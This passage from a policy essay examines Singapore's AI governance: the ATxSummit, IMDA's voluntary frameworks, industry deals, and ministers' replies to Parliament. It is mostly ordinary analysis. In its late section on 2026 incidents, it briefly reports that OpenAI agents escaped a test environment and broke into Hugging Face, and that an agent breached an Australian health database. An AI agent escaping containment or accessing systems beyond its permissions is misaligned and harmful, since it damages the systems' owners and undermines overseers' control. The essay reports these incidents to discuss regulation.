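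Singapore also uses the event to speak for small states, which have little influence over AI rules when they act alone. In 2022 it signed a digital cooperation agreement with Brunei. In 2024 it announced that it was writing an AI governance playbook with Rwanda for the Digital Forum of Small States, a group Singapore supports. The United Nations' advisory body on AI held its final meeting in Singapore on 28 and 29 May that year, and its members discussed small states' concerns with fellows of the forum, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore Prepares Ahead to Leverage Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* (2024). Singapore could therefore present small states' views to the UN's advisers in the same week as its summit.

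The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the most ambitious of these efforts. Scientists agreed on it after the second Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025. It sets out the research they consider most urgent in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them once they are in use. Teo told the 2025 summit that it would be the basis for that afternoon's Ministerial Roundtable on Digital Trust and would shape ministers' thinking on policy. A group including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Zhang Ya-Qin and Max Tegmark updated it on 18 May 2026, two days before Teo's speech at that year's summit.

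Most of the work again took place outside the summit, which served to present the Consensus, a scientific document, to ministers. IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (2025) records that the roundtable received the Consensus but mentions no decision, funding or joint statement from the ministers. The document probably matters more to researchers and their funders than to the governments at the roundtable.

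President Tharman Shanmugaratnam made the strongest case for such gatherings at the 2025 gala dinner. The seven or eight leading AI companies, he argued, were racing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and their incentives made safety "in truth a secondary objective". He thought a general slowdown was unrealistic, because some would always take advantage of others' restraint, and that a new system of global governance would take time. In *Governing AI* (2025), he therefore called for "coalitions of the willing" in which governments, scientists, companies and civil society would write rules sector by sector, and he cited the Consensus as a good example. But the summit has yet to produce an agreement that would cost companies money, which is much harder to reach than an agreement among scientists on what to study.

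The main ministerial meeting of 2026, the ASEAN-US AI Ministerial Roundtable on 20 May, was about trade and development as much as safety. Teo attended with digital ministers from Southeast Asia, the ASEAN Secretariat, the US government and executives of Amazon and Google. They discussed how small businesses could use AI, how the United States and its companies could help with skills and technology, and how to strengthen AI assurance in the region. The meeting launched a programme called "The Road to 50 Years of ASEAN-US Relations", but IMDA's account contains no specific commitment on AI. In June Teo said that Singapore would seek to align the region's approaches to AI governance when it chairs ASEAN (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*).

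The summit's firmest diplomatic results have been narrow agreements, each with a named partner and a defined task. In 2022, for instance, IMDA agreed with a Montreal centre of AI expertise to test whether privacy-enhancing technologies could help organisations use data across borders without breaking privacy rules. In 2025, Singapore finished comparing AI Verify's testing framework with that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that companies working in both countries could more easily meet the expectations of both.

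### The announcements of 20 May 2026

ATxSG and IMDA jointly issued the main release from the 2026 summit, and governance was a small part of it. The release contains eight announcements, counting each project once. Two were about governance (the revised agentic framework and the white paper with Google), and the other six were about investment, research or deployment.

The largest announcement was an agreement between MDDI and OpenAI, under which the company committed more than S$300 million to "OpenAI for Singapore", a programme to develop uses of AI, train people and widen access to the technology. MDDI also announced a National AI Partnership with Google, covering AI for social problems, workforce training and a secure and trusted AI ecosystem. NVIDIA is opening a laboratory to research more efficient computing and AI that controls robots and other machines. IMDA and two partners will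 open a district in Punggol, in north-east Singapore, to trial delivery, cleaning and security robots. Temus, a technology firm set up by Temasek, will hire 50 people for an "AI Foundry". A state research institute is updating its MERaLiON model.

A stricter count would include Temus's separate agreement with AI Singapore, a national AI programme, making the ratio seven to two. The categories also overlap. The Punggol trials, for example, will examine safety and possible regulatory problems. Still, the release was mostly about business, as was the next day's, whose title referred to initiatives to "Drive AI Deployment at Scale". The 2024 summit also featured business initiatives, including a plan to help 50,000 small businesses adopt digital technology and a start-up programme with NVIDIA.

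OpenAI's S$300 million commitment is the only sum of money in the 2026 release. It is six times the public money announced for digital trust in 2021, but the two are hard to compare because IMDA gives no timetable or breakdown for it. The amount could include salaries, offices, grants or free use of OpenAI's products. The commitment is also based on a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not legally binding.

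Google appears throughout the release. It signed the national partnership, commented on the agentic framework, supplied a case study for it and sent executives to the ministerial roundtable. It also worked with IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency on the AI Agents Sandbox. The sandbox opened in August 2025 to test "computer use" agents, which operate software on a screen as a person would. The partners' white paper uses the results to advise governments that want to use such agents. Because Google builds agents, it has technical knowledge that the agencies need, but it also has an interest in what governments conclude about agents.

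Teo explained in her speech why deals and guidance appear side by side. She called partnerships and governance the two "critical enablers" of the National AI Missions, the government's plans to transform four economic sectors with AI. She said Singapore's home market is small, but companies value its international connections and record of adopting technology in a trusted way. Good governance is therefore part of what Singapore offers investors, and the summit is a natural place to advertise it.

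### Publicity

IMDA promotes the event heavily. Its ATxSG releases have listed contacts at outside public relations firms: Hill+Knowlton Strategies in 2023, Omnicom's PR group in 2024, and Archetype in 2025 and 2026. News agencies in Australia and Japan have republished some of these releases in full, with notices that the agencies did not write them. An article about the summit on a news site may therefore be IMDA's own account.

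CNA's *The AI questions Asia must answer next* (2026) needs similar care. The Singapore broadcaster published this article about the summit on 2 July in Brand Studio, its section for branded content, and labelled it a "Brand Story". The main image's file name includes "imda-atxsummit", which suggests that IMDA was involved but does not establish that the agency paid for the article.

An independent report by the technology journalist Alfred Siew, *ATxSummit* (2026), was less flattering. At the entrance he found huge posters of Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom the organisers called "luminaries". A few hours before the doors opened, Meta had dismissed 8,000 employees, about 100 of them in Singapore. Siew thought the talks on AI safeguards were often illuminating and expected the deals with Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA to bring good jobs. But the advice that young people should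 be adaptable grated on him, because retraining would not have saved the jobs of people dismissed so that a company could cut costs or spend more on AI.

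## Can one agency both promote the AI industry and govern it?

IMDA helps AI companies grow and also advises them and their customers on how to use AI safely. These two jobs conflict when a safeguard would cost a company money or delay a product, because an agency that wants the company to invest in Singapore has a reason to ask for fewer or weaker safeguards.

### The case for concern

The first part of the argument is well documented, since IMDA itself lists economic development among its roles. It also hosts a summit that would be worth much less without the leading technology companies. How far the summit depends on their money can only be inferred, because the organisers' announcements give no budget or sponsorship figures.

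Google and OpenAI both reached agreements at the 2026 summit with MDDI, IMDA's parent ministry, so IMDA's own officials may not have negotiated the terms. But IMDA publicised the agreements, and it answers to MDDI.

Companies also help write the guidance that applies to them or their customers. Google and Amazon Web Services contributed to the agentic AI framework. Chee reported that IMDA consulted more than 20 firms, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, for the agent-testing kit of October 2026. IMDA also regulates Singtel as a telecoms operator.

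Google is the clearest case of overlap, because it signed a partnership at the summit and helped with both documents. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Google is also working with IMDA and three internet infrastructure companies, Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox. They are exploring whether the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, could identify and verify AI agents across platforms. Such a system would be useful, but the companies that help design it would have a say in how their competitors' agents are verified.

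Microsoft works even more closely with IMDA on safety. It tested AI Verify before the 2022 launch and joined the AI Verify Foundation, and on 12 June 2026 CNA reported a partnership between the two on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models. They argued that AI is moving faster than any single organisation can manage. This is a fair reason to cooperate, but it also means IMDA is learning about frontier risks from a company that sells AI.

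IMDA may depend on companies more for knowledge than for investment. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong acknowledged on 28 October that what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Splitting IMDA in two would not end this dependence, since a separate regulator would need the same information.

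The last step in the argument, that IMDA asks less of companies because of these ties, is an inference. The summit announcements and the ministers' answers to Parliament contain no evidence that IMDA weakened a rule in return for an investment, but this is only mildly reassuring because official statements would be unlikely to record such an exchange. IMDA's AI guidance is also voluntary, so there is no binding rule for a company to weaken. Any influence would more likely lead to a milder recommendation or to a law not being proposed.

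Industry influence is easier to see where a law exists, because residents can compare the old and new texts and see what they lost. Colorado passed the first comprehensive American state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then repealed it and passed a narrower one that doesn't mention discrimination. Chee (2026) reports in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that observers saw this as a response to industry complaints and to a federal order against "onerous" state laws.

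In a column on the May 2026 summit, journalist Alfred Siew writes that Singapore's leaders will find it harder to present AI as a force for good while billionaires make the money and other people lose their jobs. He worries more about who benefits from AI than about IMDA's two roles, and does not accuse the agency of a conflict of interest. He also quotes Ajay Banga, president of the World Bank Group, as saying that nobody can persuade private companies to do something that "does not meet the needs of their investors". Banga was talking about jobs, but the same difficulty applies to voluntary safeguards, which companies are most likely to adopt when they are cheap or good for business.

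### The government's reply

Ministers mostly defend the voluntary approach and say less about whether one agency should have both roles. The fullest statement is a written reply of 7 July 2026 to the MP Alex Yeo, who had asked when a high-risk use of AI would warrant regulation. MDDI (2026) answered that this depends on how an organisation uses the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. Guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset", but they give regulators feedback for future policy. On this view, IMDA needs to work closely with companies to learn which rules would be practical.

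The record supports part of this. The case studies in the agentic framework describe controls that other companies can copy, and officials could hardly have written them without help from the companies that built the systems. IMDA also revised the framework twice within five months of its launch, much faster than Parliament usually amends a law, which matters because AI agents change so quickly.

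Ministers add that a small country cannot set the rules for AI by itself. Teo made this point in September, and Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan made it at the UN General Assembly on 26 September. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China were accelerating, and that he called for institutions that could set safeguards and standards.

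The small-country argument is strong for frontier models, because most of their developers are abroad and could withhold a product from a market of six million people. It is much weaker for businesses that use AI in Singapore. The government can require a local hospital or employer to test an AI system even if other countries do not, and those organisations cannot easily leave.

Ministers also deny that promotion and safety are opposed. Teo has called trust core to a vibrant AI hub, and Chee describes the October testing kit as one of several tools meant to establish Singapore's reputation as an AI safety testbed. This is partly right, because a country that advertises trustworthy AI has a lot to lose from a scandal. But launches and publicity can also sustain a reputation for a long time before it is tested, and an agency protecting its reputation may be reluctant to publicise failures.

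### What is binding and what is published

Other binding laws besides data protection law already apply to AI. The police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams that involve AI. The Workplace Fairness Act, which MDDI described in July as upcoming, will apply to employers that use AI tools. Parliament has also amended election law to prevent the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing candidates. That amendment is close to being an AI law, although the law firm HSF Kramer states that Singapore has no AI-specific legislation.

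None of these laws requires companies to follow IMDA's AI frameworks, and MPs have repeatedly asked whether that will change. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk tools, and how the ministry would audit models against the Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and that it had tried to offer practical support. In a later answer on disclosure rules for sensitive uses such as healthcare, MDDI called IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots a "voluntary baseline".

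In May, Sylvia Lim asked the most direct question: what would turn the voluntary agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors? MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's advice on human approval and said it would keep monitoring how organisations use agents, but did not say what would prompt the change. The July reply to Yeo gave general factors but no threshold, and made no commitment on his other question, whether the government would require human oversight of automated decisions such as hiring. Companies and the public therefore cannot tell what would lead to regulation.

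Singapore has gone further in finance. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they will take effect on 7 October 2027, though institutions may phase them in, and they cover clear accountability, risks throughout an AI system's life and AI bought from outside suppliers. These are also guidelines, but they set out what MAS expects of firms it supervises, so a bank would be unwise to ignore them.

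MAS also has a mandate to develop Singapore as a financial centre. Its example suggests that an agency can promote an industry and still make firm demands of it if it has the power to supervise the companies. IMDA has this power over telecoms and media companies, but not over AI developers.

The limited publication of test results is a weak point. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation chose not to see how the 17 applications scored, so they had no adverse results to publish. Companies that run the testing software themselves can keep a bad score private. Keeping results private protects commercial secrets and may encourage companies to test, but it prevents customers from using the results to compare products.

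There is also evidence that IMDA can publish unflattering results while working with industry. In its joint tests with Google, an agent put irrelevant personal details into applications for social assistance, and IMDA and Google published the finding. The failure came from an experiment, though, and publishing a bad result for a product already on sale would be a harder test of IMDA's independence.

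Denise Wong's appointment as data protection commissioner in April 2026 removed one direct conflict, but she is still a senior IMDA official whose group promotes AI. Her powers as commissioner cover only personal data, so they could apply if an AI agent leaked customers' records, but probably not if it deleted a company's files or gave bad engineering advice.

### An outside assessment and the British alternative

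The Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* is broadly favourable to Singapore's approach. It describes existing law as an "enforced floor" on which testing and assurance build, and credits Singapore with a strong record of enforcing that law. Its premise is that "demonstrable trust" can serve some of the purposes of a comprehensive AI statute.

The argument depends on the word "demonstrable". Testing can replace some regulation if customers, insurers or officials see the results and act on them, for instance by refusing to buy a system that fails. Singapore has built much of what this requires, including testing methods and accredited testers. It is less clear that buyers see enough results to reward the safer companies, and a careless company can decline to be tested.

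Britain divides the roles between Ofcom, an independent regulator that oversees telecoms and broadcasting, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promotes the technology industry. For AI, Britain relies mainly on its existing regulators. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department, told Parliament in April 2026 that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

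This separation gives a British regulator more freedom to criticise a company that ministers are courting. But government and industry still work closely together on frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, which is part of Narayan's department, has tested more than 30 models and works with AI companies to assess their models' safeguards and suggest improvements. Britain has separated promotion from enforcement, but its technical experts still work within the department that promotes the industry, much as Singapore's do.

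### The statements of September to November 2026

A series of incidents put the voluntary approach under more pressure in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health database in June.

Teo made her comparison with aviation on 17 September, between these two disclosures. She wrote that airlines must train their staff and apply safeguards consistently, or nobody would board. Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that Teo cited AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Model AI Governance Frameworks as work already under way. The comparison shows how much is still missing, because aviation safety rules are compulsory and an airline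 that ignores them can lose its licence, while nothing on Teo's list binds a company in that way.

Her tone was firmer on 2 October, when she wrote that frontier companies' own safeguards are important but insufficient because malicious users can turn to models that anyone can download and run. Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, also quotes her principle that safeguards and human oversight should be stronger where an AI action could have a bigger impact. Four days later, she told Parliament in writing that Singapore was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk AI.

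Elysia Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that on 7 October Tan Kiat How told MPs the government was reviewing how to "adapt and strengthen" its frameworks for more autonomous systems. MDDI (2025) had used almost the same sentence a year earlier, when answering Andre Low's question about regulating agents. In the meantime, IMDA published the agentic framework and revised it twice. The testing kit followed a week after Tan Kiat How spoke. All of this was voluntary guidance, so another review may well produce more voluntary guidance.

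MP Alex Yam also asked whether Singapore requires AI developers to report incidents faster than OpenAI did, which discovered the Australian breach in August and told the authorities weeks later. In his reported answer, Tan Kiat How did not mention any such requirement. He said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility, but "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us", according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). He added that the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting. Not waiting to be told is sensible advice on cyber defence, but Singapore still depends on a developer's goodwill if an agent causes harm that nobody else notices.

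Since then ministers have continued to favour cooperation. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier companies for more transparency. On 28 October Wong made a more specific proposal, under which interested countries would agree on categories of AI incident and securely exchange information, including about near misses that existing rules may not require anyone to report. That would begin to reduce governments' reliance on what developers choose to disclose, but it is a proposed pilot and would need other countries to join.

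Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state at MDDI, set out the government's position again on 4 November. The MP Tin Pei Ling had proposed a national registry in which anyone could verify an AI agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. Lau supported the aim, but said the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards before deciding whether a registry was needed. GovTech is already developing an internal registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them.
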